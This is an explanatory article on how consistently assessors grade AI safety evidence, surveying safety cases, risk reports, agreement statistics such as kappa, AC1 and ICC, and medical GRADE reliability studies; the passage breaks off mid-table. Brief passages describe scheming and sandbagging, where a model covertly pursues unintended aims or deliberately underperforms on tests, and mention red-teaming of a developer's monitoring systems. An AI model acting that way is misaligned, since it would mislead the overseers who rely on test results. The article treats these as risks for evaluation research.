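# Do different assessors agree when they grade the sufficiency of AI safety evidence?

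## What does it mean to grade the sufficiency of AI safety evidence?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and several publish the results with a conclusion about how safe the system is. An *assessor*, who may be a person, a team or an AI model, then judges whether the results support that conclusion. Assessors usually express this judgment as a grade from a short ordered list. For example, they might grade a risk as "low", a safeguard as "partially addressed", or a set of tests as "weak confirmation" of a claim. Two competent assessors who read the same results may pick different grades. Researchers in medicine, financial auditing and safety engineering have measured how often this happens in their own fields, but such work has barely begun in AI.

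### The documents and the people who judge them

The safety case is the oldest of the documents that assessors work from. The British nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries from car-making to healthcare took it up later. In a safety case, a developer makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the model cannot carry out this kind of cyberattack". The evidence is test results and other data. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, often through smaller claims.

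Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers never intended. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument is that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, to do such harm. Google DeepMind offers test results as evidence that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

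In a risk report, a developer sets out its evidence and states how large it judges a risk to be. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, avoided the term "safety case" for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) because it might suggest that the company had met a level of risk fixed beforehand, when the report was meant only to describe the level observed. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering the threats it considered, the evidence on each model's abilities and behaviour, its safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. These reports use verbal grades throughout. For example, the section on misalignment (models acting on ends their developers would reject) in the August 2026 *Risk Report* rests on eight numbered claims, including that one form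 of misalignment is "very unlikely" and that harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Red-team reports are narrower and record deliberate attempts to make a system behave unsafely or to bypass its safeguards, along with the findings and usually their severity. For example, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Readers can't judge how safe a system is from a list of vulnerabilities alone, because a short list may mean that the system is strong or that the attack was weak.

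Developers write most of this material and are also its first assessors. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report, colleagues look for gaps in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the manager in charge of the policy) decide whether the assessment is adequate. The 2025 pilot report was published with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote the assessment itself, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case was more limited. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with the company.

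In government, the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and its researchers have drafted templates for them. Index makers score companies against one another. For example, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies on 65 criteria, based on each company's own policies for managing catastrophic risk.

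### Risk level, evidence quality and sufficiency

All these assessors make three different judgments that the everyday word "safe" covers. *Risk level* is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Evidence quality* is how well a single test was designed and run, and how closely it resembles real use. *Sufficiency* is whether the whole body of evidence supports a particular claim as firmly as the decision at hand requires. A *sufficiency grade* records an assessor's judgment of sufficiency as one of a set of ordered categories.

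An invented case shows how they can differ. A hospital wants to let an AI agent tidy its patient records. The developer claims that the agent will wrongly delete a record in fewer than one task in a thousand, and reports 300 realistic test tasks with no wrongful deletions. Two assessors who read the file both guess that the true rate is about one in five thousand, so they agree that the risk is low. Both also think the tests were well designed and honestly run. One grades the evidence sufficient because an earlier version of the agent ran for a year without trouble and she sees no reason to expect the new one to do worse.

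The other assessor grades it insufficient because there are too few tests to support the claim. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 tests, that chance falls below 5% only for failure rates above roughly one in a hundred, and the claim is ten times stricter. According to *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 clean tests to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in ten, and 2,995 to show that it is no higher than one in a thousand.

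These two agree about the agent but disagree about whether a predecessor's record may fill the gap that the tests leave open. Discussing the risk further would not resolve this, but a written rule on what counts as admissible support might resolve it quickly. Similarly, both teams that reviewed Anthropic's pilot report endorsed the company's "very low" risk level but doubted some of the argument and evidence behind it, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledged.

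Sufficiency is a relation between evidence and a claim, so the grade can change when only the claim does. The reviewers of the Gemini safety case assessed how well Google DeepMind's stealth tests represented the real ability, how clearly the model had failed them, and how far the failures would carry over to deployment. They found moderate confirmation for the claim that Gemini does not robustly show top human-level stealth *on those tasks*, but only weak confirmation for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. If one assessor reads a claim narrowly and another reads it broadly, and neither says so, their grades will differ even if they weigh every test identically.

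### The scales in use

Nearly all the grades in this field use an *ordinal scale*, which ranks categories without specifying how far apart they are. For example, "moderate" is higher than "weak", but by no defined amount. The table compares some of these scales with GRADE, the standard system in medicine. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) describes how GRADE assessors rate a whole body of evidence by marking it down from a starting level that depends on study design.

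| Where it is in use | Grades | What the grade describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | verbal levels such as "very low" and "low" | the risk that remains after safeguards |
| Stelling and colleagues | 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 100% | how fully a company's framework addresses a criterion |
| *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* | strong, moderate or weak confirmation; mixed or neutral; disconfirmation | how far the evidence favours a claim over its denial |
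| *R-BED* | supported (bounded), unresolved, refuted; also "not applicable" | whether the evidence establishes the claim within stated limits |
| GRADE | high, moderate, low, very low | certainty in a body of medical evidence |

The right-hand column matters more than the middle one. Anthropic's "low" is a risk level, not a verdict on the evidence. The percentages describe what a company has written down, so a framework could score well even if the company set its danger thresholds far too high, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Only the last three rows come close to sufficiency grades, and even they treat unfavorable findings differently. In GRADE, "very low" means that the evidence gives little certainty, not that it points the other way. *R-BED* separates "unresolved" from "refuted" for this reason, and warns that unresolved is "not synonymous with safe".

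Using percentages can also lead assessors to do arithmetic that an ordinal scale may not support. Stelling and colleagues combine their scores into weighted averages, which treats the step from "partially addressed" (25%) to "moderately addressed" (50%) as equal to the step from there to "well addressed" (75%). Verbal levels, by contrast, can be too coarse to show a change. Anthropic judged the overall risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", so it gave the same grade to models whose risk it ranked differently. Assessors agree more easily on a scale with a few wide categories, but their agreement is then less informative.

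### Agreement and correctness

Assessors agree when they give the same evidence the same grade. A grade is correct when the evidence supports the claim to the degree the grade indicates. If each item has only one correct grade, at least one of two assessors is wrong wherever they differ, so a pair who differ on 40% of items can average at most 80% correct. Agreement doesn't show that grades are correct, because two assessors can give the same wrong grade on every item.

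Shared error is a concern with AI because the system under test may distort the evidence. A model might sandbag, meaning it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The reviewers of the Gemini safety case objected that Google DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. If a model did sandbag, every assessor who took its scores at face value would grade the evidence too generously. Adding assessors from outside the company would not help if they relied on the same scores. *R-BED* grades how separate the people who produce the evidence are from those who build the system, but cautions that independence does not make evidence correct.

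Later events don't reliably show whether a grade was sound. A claim can turn out false even though its evidence was graded correctly, and a system released on weak evidence may happen to cause no harm. Medicine has so far distinguished the strength of evidence from the truth of a claim more carefully than AI has. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) labels medical claims separately for strength of evidence and for truth. Its collection includes 396 false claims with the highest evidence grade, most of which describe practices that a trial had overturned.

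Comparing assessors also presupposes that they saw the same material, which in AI they often have not. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so an outsider cannot repeat the judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that the field needs more published evidence before more verdicts. She is probably right about many of the claims. That is also a reason to study agreement, because wide disagreement over a claim may mean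 that its wording is too loose to grade.

### What depends on agreement

Judgments about whether safety evidence is sufficient inform release decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and rule on the deployment plans that follow from it. The company also asks outside reviewers whether a risk report contains "sufficient information" to assess the risks. If another qualified reviewer would have answered differently, the outcome depends partly on whom the company asked.

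Comparisons between companies are even more sensitive to small changes in grades. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. If their 65 criteria counted equally, raising Google DeepMind's grade from 25% to 50% on three of them would put it ahead of Meta.

Laws and policies also increasingly depend on such judgments. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office safety frameworks that meet set criteria. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety and that third parties determine which arguments are adequate, but it acknowledges that one actor's view of good risk assessment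 "may be very different from another's". Such a standard constrains developers only to the extent that assessors agree on what "strong" means.

Older fields have long had to judge whether evidence is sufficient. Medical guideline panels grade bodies of evidence on an ordered scale, and doctors act on the result. Financial auditors must decide when they have enough evidence to sign an opinion on a company's own accounts, much as an outside evaluator works from an AI developer's own record of its tests. The AI field took the idea of a safety case from safety engineering.

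AI differs from medicine, auditing and engineering, mostly in ways that make its safety evidence harder to grade. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers build up a safety case from early design to decommissioning, while AI developers tend to argue from tests on a finished model. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover what a model can do only after training it, that they often have no settled right answer to test it against, and that its behaviour may change with the next update. Agreement figures from those fields are therefore best read as what trained people achieve with established rules and fairly stable subject matter. AI assessors have neither yet, so they are unlikely to do better.

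## How is agreement between assessors measured, and when do the numbers mislead?

The simplest measure is *exact agreement*, the share of items to which two assessors give the same grade. If two assessors grade the safety evidence for 100 AI systems as sufficient or insufficient, and their grades match for 91 systems, their exact agreement is 91%. Developers want to know how often a different reviewer would have given the same grade, and exact agreement comes close to measuring that. But assessors can also match without having learned anything from the evidence. Two people who each marked the evidence sufficient for a random 90 of the 100 systems, without reading any of it, would match on about 82.

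### Correcting for chance

*Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the observed agreement with what such careless grading would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is exact agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Pₑ equals the share of dossiers that the first assessor graded sufficient times the share that the second did, plus the same product for "insufficient". The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and kappa is the fraction of that maximum that the assessors achieved. Kappa is 1 if they always match, 0 if they match only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they match less often. The two people who never opened the dossiers would score about 0.

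"Chance" here means that each assessor keeps their own mix of grades but assigns them without regard to the evidence. Two assessors with very different mixes would match less often by chance, so the correction lowers their score less. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) shows the effect with invented data. In one table, two people say yes to 60 and 70 of 100 items, and kappa is 0.13. In another, they say yes to 60 and 30, and kappa is 0.26. Exact agreement is 60% in both. The pair whose standards are further apart gets the higher kappa, so a higher kappa doesn't always mean that assessors apply more similar standards.

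### Partial credit for near misses

Cohen's original kappa ignores the order of the grades. On a scale that runs from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, it counts "strong" against "moderate" as just as bad as "strong" against "disconfirmation". *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit when grades are close:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Both quantities are averages that weight each pair of grades according to how far apart the two grades are. If the grades run from 0 to N, as in *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a grading platform, the linear weight for grades *i* and *j* is |*i* − *j*|/N and the quadratic weight is (*i* − *j*)²/N². On a five-grade scale, a difference of one grade receives a quarter of the maximum penalty with linear weights and a sixteenth with quadratic weights.

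According to *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020), linear weighted kappa is a weighted average of the ordinary kappas obtained by splitting the scale in two at each possible point. It therefore suits cases where a pass mark matters but nobody has set it yet. Quadratic weighted kappa can instead be read as an intraclass correlation, which is explained below.

Weighted figures are usually higher than exact agreement, sometimes by a lot. Suppose two assessors grade 80 dossiers on a five-grade scale, and each uses every grade 16 times. They match on 40 dossiers and are one grade apart on the other 40. Exact agreement is 50% and unweighted kappa is 0.38, but linear weighted kappa is 0.69 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.88. The high weighted figures are justified because the assessors were never more than one grade apart, while random grading with the same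 mix would often have put them three or four apart. But if a developer may release a system on "moderate" evidence and not on "weak" evidence, a one-grade difference can determine whether the system is released.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) shows the same effect with real ratings. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing deployed AI systems on a four-point readiness scale, and a second person independently re-rated seven of them. They matched on five and were one point apart on two. Kappa is 0.53 unweighted, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. The abstract gives only the 0.74, but Ansari had committed to quadratic weights before seeing the second set of ratings, and he also reports the other two values. He calculates that changing a single rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13. With only seven items, the raw count of five matches and two near misses is more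 informative than any of the three kappas.

### Larger panels and missing grades

Cohen's kappa, weighted or not, applies to two assessors who both grade every item. Review panels are often larger, and members may drop out or grade only the dossiers they have time for. *Krippendorff's alpha* covers these cases:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between grades of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the grades were shuffled randomly among the items. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two grades, so alpha can treat them as unordered labels, ranks or numbers. Alpha works for any number of assessors and doesn't require every assessor to grade every item.

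Alpha estimates chance agreement from all the assessors' grades pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each assessor's own distribution of grades. For two assessors and unordered labels with none missing, alpha approaches an older statistic called Scott's pi as the number of items grows (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*). *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, states that alpha and kappa are mathematically equivalent in this case, which is not quite right. The difference between them is small when the assessors are about equally lenient.

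*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used alpha to measure agreement among sixteen volunteers who scored reports on AI models' social impacts. Two volunteers, in varying pairs, independently scored each item in a subset. Alpha, with scores treated as ordered, was 0.75 for reports published when a model was released and 0.83 for later ones. Across both sets, the pairs matched exactly on 85.4% of 390 judgments and came within one point on 96.2%. These percentages show that most disagreements were small, with only fifteen larger than one point.

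### When nearly every dossier gets the same grade

Correcting for chance makes agreement scores misleading when most dossiers get the same grade. The table shows two invented sets of 100 dossiers. The assessors disagree on nine dossiers in each set, but almost every dossier passes in Set A and only about half pass in Set B.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both grade it sufficient | 90 | 46 |
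| Only the first assessor grades it sufficient | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second assessor grades it sufficient | 4 | 4 |
| Both grade it insufficient | 1 | 45 |
| Exact agreement | 91% | 91% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 89.6% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on "insufficient" | 0.18 | 0.91 |

In Set A, the first assessor passes 95 dossiers and the second passes 94. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.896, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.13. In Set B, the first assessor passes 51 and the second passes 50. Chance agreement is 0.51 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.82.

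Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox, and they disagree about whether kappa is at fault. Kilem Gwet thinks it is. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), he objects that kappa's chance term is calculated from all the grades, as if people had assigned every one of them at random. His alternative, *AC1*, changes only the chance term. With two grades, that term is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average of the two assessors' pass rates. In Set A, *p* is 0.945 and the chance term is only 0.104, so AC1 is (0.91 − 0.104) / (1 − 0.104), or 0.90. A version called AC2 handles ordered grades.

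Kraemer and colleagues reply, in the same account, that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the items are very similar. On this view, the low kappa in Set A accurately reflects how little the items differed.

Both sides have a point, because the two measures capture different things. In Set A, a second assessor would probably have given a dossier the same grade, and the AC1 of 0.90 reflects that. But it doesn't show that the assessors largely disagreed about which dossiers were weak. Ten dossiers received at least one "insufficient", and only one of them received it from both assessors. According to Shankar and Bangdiwala, Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein proposed reporting agreement separately for each grade. For "insufficient", this is twice the number of dossiers that both assessors gave that grade, divided by the total number of times either assessor used it: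 2 × 1 / (5 + 6), or 0.18. This is probably the most useful single figure for safety evidence, since failing to spot a weak case is usually the more serious mistake.

The problem is common in practice. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that, with two people and two outcomes, it tends to appear once the prevalence of one outcome reaches only about 60%. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846. If one person gives every item the same grade, kappa is exactly 0 however often the other person agrees. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms. Weighting kappa does not remove the problem. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, ratings of one quality matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one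 point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11 with either set of weights.

AI safety reports are likely to look like Set A. Most of them conclude that risk is low, partly because developers tend to publish them for systems they have decided to use or release. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that lopsided labels are common in safety evaluation generally. If two assessors graded the published reports and passed nearly all of them, the same grades could produce 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.13. Neither figure would be much help in predicting how the pair would grade a bad report, because they would have seen so few.

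Changing just one of the 200 grades could also move kappa a lot. If the second assessor had passed the one dossier in Set A that both graded insufficient, kappa would fall from 0.13 to −0.05. If the second assessor had instead failed one of the four dossiers that only the first assessor failed, kappa would rise to 0.29. A study of whether assessors catch weak evidence has to include enough weak dossiers.

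### Items, leniency and the rest

Kappa and alpha each give one figure for agreement, with no indication of why assessors differ. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) comes from a calculation that separates the reasons. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a model in which every score is a sum:

grade = overall average + item + leniency + residual

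The item term is how far a dossier lies above or below the average dossier. Leniency is how far an assessor's grades tend to lie above or below everyone else's. The residual is whatever remains, such as a misread table or one assessor's special distrust of a certain kind of test. If V stands for the variance of each term, which measures how widely it spreads, the reliability of a single assessor's grade is:

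ICC = V(items) / [V(items) + V(leniency) + V(residual)]

Suppose that real differences between dossiers account for 0.50 of the variation in grades, differences in assessors' leniency for 0.10 and the residual for 0.40. The ICC is then 0.50, and the other half of the variation depends on who did the grading and on chance.

Averaging the grades of a three-person panel improves reliability. All three assessors grade the same dossier, so the item term is the same for each and its variance stays at 0.50. Leniency and the residual differ between assessors, and averaging over three independent assessors cuts their combined variance to a third, from 0.50 to about 0.167. The reliability of the mean grade is therefore 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.167) = 0.75.

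The same reasoning works for a panel of any size. Call the reliability of one assessor ρ, so that the unwanted share is 1 − ρ. With *k* assessors that share shrinks to (1 − ρ)/*k*, and reliability becomes ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*]. Multiplying the top and bottom by *k* gives the *Spearman–Brown formula*:

reliability of the mean of *k* assessors = *k*ρ / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

For three assessors this is 3 × 0.50 / (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, as before. The gains get smaller as the panel grows. Five assessors reach 0.83, and reaching 0.90 requires nine.

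Readers need to know whether a published agreement figure describes one assessor or a panel's average. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade and an ICC of 0.802 for panel means. Both figures are correct, but a company that hires one reviewer should expect reliability near the lower one.

The formula also assumes that assessors make their errors independently. Averaging does not remove an error the whole panel shares. The calculation counts such an error as a real difference between dossiers, so shared error can raise the reliability estimate.

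Whether to include leniency in the formula depends on how people will use the grades. The version above includes it and measures *absolute agreement*. Leaving leniency out of the denominator gives a *consistency* ICC, here 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40) = 0.56. Absolute agreement is the right measure when a dossier has to clear a fixed bar before release, because a strict assessor and a generous one may reach opposite decisions. Consistency is enough if the same people grade every company and only the ranking matters, since a strict assessor marks everyone down alike. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both, because a clear gap between them is a sign that some assessors are consistently more lenient than others.

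If assessors differ greatly in leniency, they may see the same strengths and weaknesses but draw the line between grades in different places, and agreeing on where the line lies could help a lot. A large residual is harder to interpret because, when each assessor grades each dossier only once, nobody can tell a considered view about that dossier from a slip the assessor would not repeat. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, explains that separating the two requires repeated trials in the similar case of test-takers and questions.

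All these calculations treat grades as numbers with equal steps between them, but the steps on an ordinal scale may not be equal. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this assumption usually defensible when there are at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. Quadratic weighted kappa makes the same assumption.

### Why the choice of dossiers changes the result

Reliability depends on the dossiers chosen for the study as well as on the assessors, because the choice of dossiers determines the item variance. The same assessors, with a leniency variance of 0.10 and a residual variance of 0.40, have an ICC of 0.50 when the item variance is 0.50. If the item variance doubles, their ICC rises to 1.00 / 1.50, or 0.67, and if it halves, their ICC falls to 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33, even though their errors are just as large in all three cases.

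A study that mixes excellent and hopeless safety cases will report higher reliability than the same assessors would achieve on real submissions from leading companies, which tend to follow similar templates and reach similar conclusions. For the same reason, Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing kappa values between studies except in broad terms.

### Which measure suits which design

The table draws on the guides by Geijer and colleagues and by Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*. Every measure in it should be reported alongside exact agreement, preferably with the full table of grades.

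| Design | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two assessors, unordered grades, both grade every item | Cohen's kappa | unstable when one grade dominates |
| Two assessors, ordered grades, both grade every item | weighted kappa | depends on the choice of weights |
| Larger or changing panel, or missing grades | Krippendorff's alpha | mixes leniency with random error |
| One grade dominates | Gwet's AC1 or AC2, beside kappa | can be high even if assessors rarely agree on the uncommon grade |
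| Numerical scores, panel averages, or an interest in leniency | ICC | assumes equal steps between grades |

Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He picked the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field could be quite different.

### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Authors often translate kappa into words with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. It labels values of zero or less "poor", values above zero and up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". No experiment showed that decisions become trustworthy at 0.61, where "substantial" begins. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged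 the divisions were arbitrary but thought the scale a useful guide.

Other scales have different cutoffs. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research* follows McHugh's scale, on which a kappa of 0.65 is only "moderate" and 0.50 is "weak". *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* sets out Koo and Li's separate labels for the ICC, on which values below 0.5 are "poor" and "good" starts at 0.75.

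An author can also change the label by changing the statistic. Ansari's seven pairs of ratings show "moderate" agreement without weights and "substantial" agreement with quadratic weights. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, two clinicians' diagnoses of a personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which would also be labelled "moderate" and "substantial". Geijer and colleagues consider the Landis and Koch labels inappropriate for AC1.

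Caban argues that the scale has no special authority in AI evaluation and proposes minimum values of alpha that rise with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 where scores decide whether a system is deployed. Raising the minimum with the stakes is sensible, but these values are also conventions, and a study can meet them without much exact agreement. The two assessors who differed on half of their 80 dossiers would have an alpha of about 0.88 if the grades were treated as ordered, which exceeds even the 0.80 minimum.

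## How well do assessors agree when grading medical evidence?

Reviewers and guideline panels in medicine have used GRADE for about two decades, and several research teams have checked whether independent assessors give the same evidence the same grade. Agreement ranges from little better than chance to near perfect, depending on the evidence and on how much written rules limit the assessors' judgment.

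### How GRADE works

GRADE assessors usually start from a *systematic review*, a study that gathers and appraises all the research on a medical question. They grade the evidence for one outcome at a time, so a review of an antidepressant might end with one grade for relief of depression and another for nausea. Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015) report in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* that more than 65 organisations had adopted GRADE.

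The assessor first sets a starting level. Evidence from randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, starts at "high". Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers compare groups they did not assign at random, starts at "low". The assessor then looks for five kinds of problem.

| Reason for rating down | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | flaws in how the studies were designed or run |
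| Inconsistency | results that differ between studies for no known reason |
| Indirectness | patients, treatments, comparisons or outcomes that differ from those in the question |
| Imprecision | too few patients or events to pin down the size of the effect |
| Publication bias | signs that unpublished studies are missing |

According to *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), assessors usually lower the grade by one level for each kind of problem, or by two if the problem is very severe. They can also raise the grade of observational evidence that has none of these problems, for any of three reasons: the effect is very large, larger doses have larger effects, or any plausible distortion would have shrunk the effect rather than created it.

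The result is one of four levels of certainty, each with its own standard wording. Examples in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* are that a treatment "reduces" a risk (high certainty), "probably" reduces it (moderate), "may" reduce it (low), or has effects that are "very uncertain" (very low).

### Seventeen judges and one doubt

GRADE's developers tested an early version of the system on themselves. In *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (Atkins, Briss and colleagues, 2005), 17 people with experience of other grading systems received the same written summaries of evidence on 12 medical questions. One question was whether to treat depressed patients with SSRIs or with older drugs called tricyclics. For the outcome of depression severity, the summary listed about a hundred randomised trials with no serious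 flaws and no important inconsistency. The only concern listed was "some uncertainty about relevance", because of the scale the trials had used to measure depression.

Six of the 17 judges graded this evidence high and eleven graded it moderate. For example, two of the judges both start at high and accept what the summary says about flaws and consistency. One thinks the doubt about relevance is too slight to lower the grade and stays at high. The other takes off a level for indirectness and ends at moderate. The trials had found no difference between the drugs, so depending on the grade, a reader would learn either that the drugs work equally well or that they *probably* do.

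All the judges had read in the summary that the doubt existed, so they differed only over how much doubt should lower the grade by a level. The summary used exactly the same words to describe the evidence on a second outcome, side effects that made patients drop out. Sixteen judges gave that evidence the same grade as before, and one raised the grade from moderate to high. Most judges therefore seem to have had a steady personal threshold, and the intraclass correlation separates out differences between such thresholds as leniency.

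The judges' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.40 across 46 outcomes and 0.27 for the 12 overall grades, one per question. *A system for rating the stability and strength of medical evidence* notes that the judges all agreed on only three of the 46 outcomes and that the median kappa was 0.09.

That median partly reflects how similar the outcomes within a question were. For example, 13 judges graded six outcomes of hormone replacement therapy, and for each outcome 11 said high and two said moderate. Two randomly chosen judges would agree 72% of the time, yet kappa is about −0.08 because the grades were split the same way on all six outcomes.

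After discussion, the judges reached consensus on all but five of 48 outcomes. Atkins and colleagues took this as a sign that most disagreements were easy to resolve, and many did come from gaps in the summaries. But the group sometimes settled on a grade that few of its members had chosen. For example, an observational source showed 58 poisoning deaths per 100,000 patients a year with tricyclics and one with SSRIs. Thirteen of the 17 judges had graded this evidence low or very low, but the group settled on moderate because the difference was large enough to justify a higher grade. A different group might not have thought of that, so one panel's consensus is weak evidence that a second panel would agree.

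### Does the procedure beat intuition?

In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) compared GRADE with unaided judgment. After two training exercises, 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group each assessed the evidence for 16 outcomes alone, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability rose from 0.31 for first impressions to 0.66 with GRADE among the students, and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the working group members.

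Mustafa and colleagues give these figures "for two individual raters", which could mean either how well two people match or how reliable their average is. Their results for larger panels point to the average. They report 0.80 and 0.74 for three people, and 0.84 and 0.79 for four. If the average of two people has reliability *R*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of one person:

ρ = *R* / (2 − *R*)

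This gives 0.49 for a single student and 0.56 for a single working group member. From those values, the formula predicts 0.74 for three students and 0.79 for three working group members, and 0.79 and 0.84 for four. These predictions are within 0.01 of the published figures if the published pairs list the working group second for two people and first for larger panels. If 0.66 were the figure for a single student, the formula would predict 0.85 for three students, which is higher than either published figure for three people.

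On this reading, a single assessor's first impression had a reliability of only 0.18 or 0.16, and using GRADE roughly tripled it. Even with GRADE, about half the variation in one person's grades came from the person or from chance. The study may somewhat overstate GRADE's benefit, because everyone used GRADE second, on evidence they had already thought about, and most participants belonged to the group that develops it.

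Mustafa and colleagues also paired people at random and asked each pair for a consensus grade, which did not improve reliability. They were probably comparing consensus grades with the average of two independent grades. If so, a second assessor still helps, but discussing the grade was no more reliable than averaging the two separate grades.

### Where assessors part ways

Two 2012 studies show which parts of the procedure cause problems. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) graded three systematic reviews from their own research centre, on bronchiolitis, torn rotator cuffs and pain after hip fracture. Two people independently graded each review, making 111 assessments in all. They had years of experience with systematic reviews but no formal training in GRADE.

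Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach to Grading the Strength*, tested a grading system similar to GRADE. The system comes from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body. It has the same main domains as GRADE, but its lowest level is "insufficient". Twenty-two experienced assessors graded the evidence on ten outcomes of antidepressants and arthritis drugs. Each worked alone and then settled any differences with a colleague. Berkman and colleagues picked outcomes that reflected the difficulties of everyday work, and six of the ten had evidence from both trials and observational studies.

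The table shows agreement between people working alone. Hartling and colleagues report kappa, or plain percentage agreement where an assessor gave every item the same rating. Berkman and colleagues report Gwet's AC1, so the figures are more comparable within a column than across columns.

| Domain | Hartling and colleagues: bronchiolitis | Rotator cuff | Hip fracture | Berkman and colleagues: trials | Observational studies |
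|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
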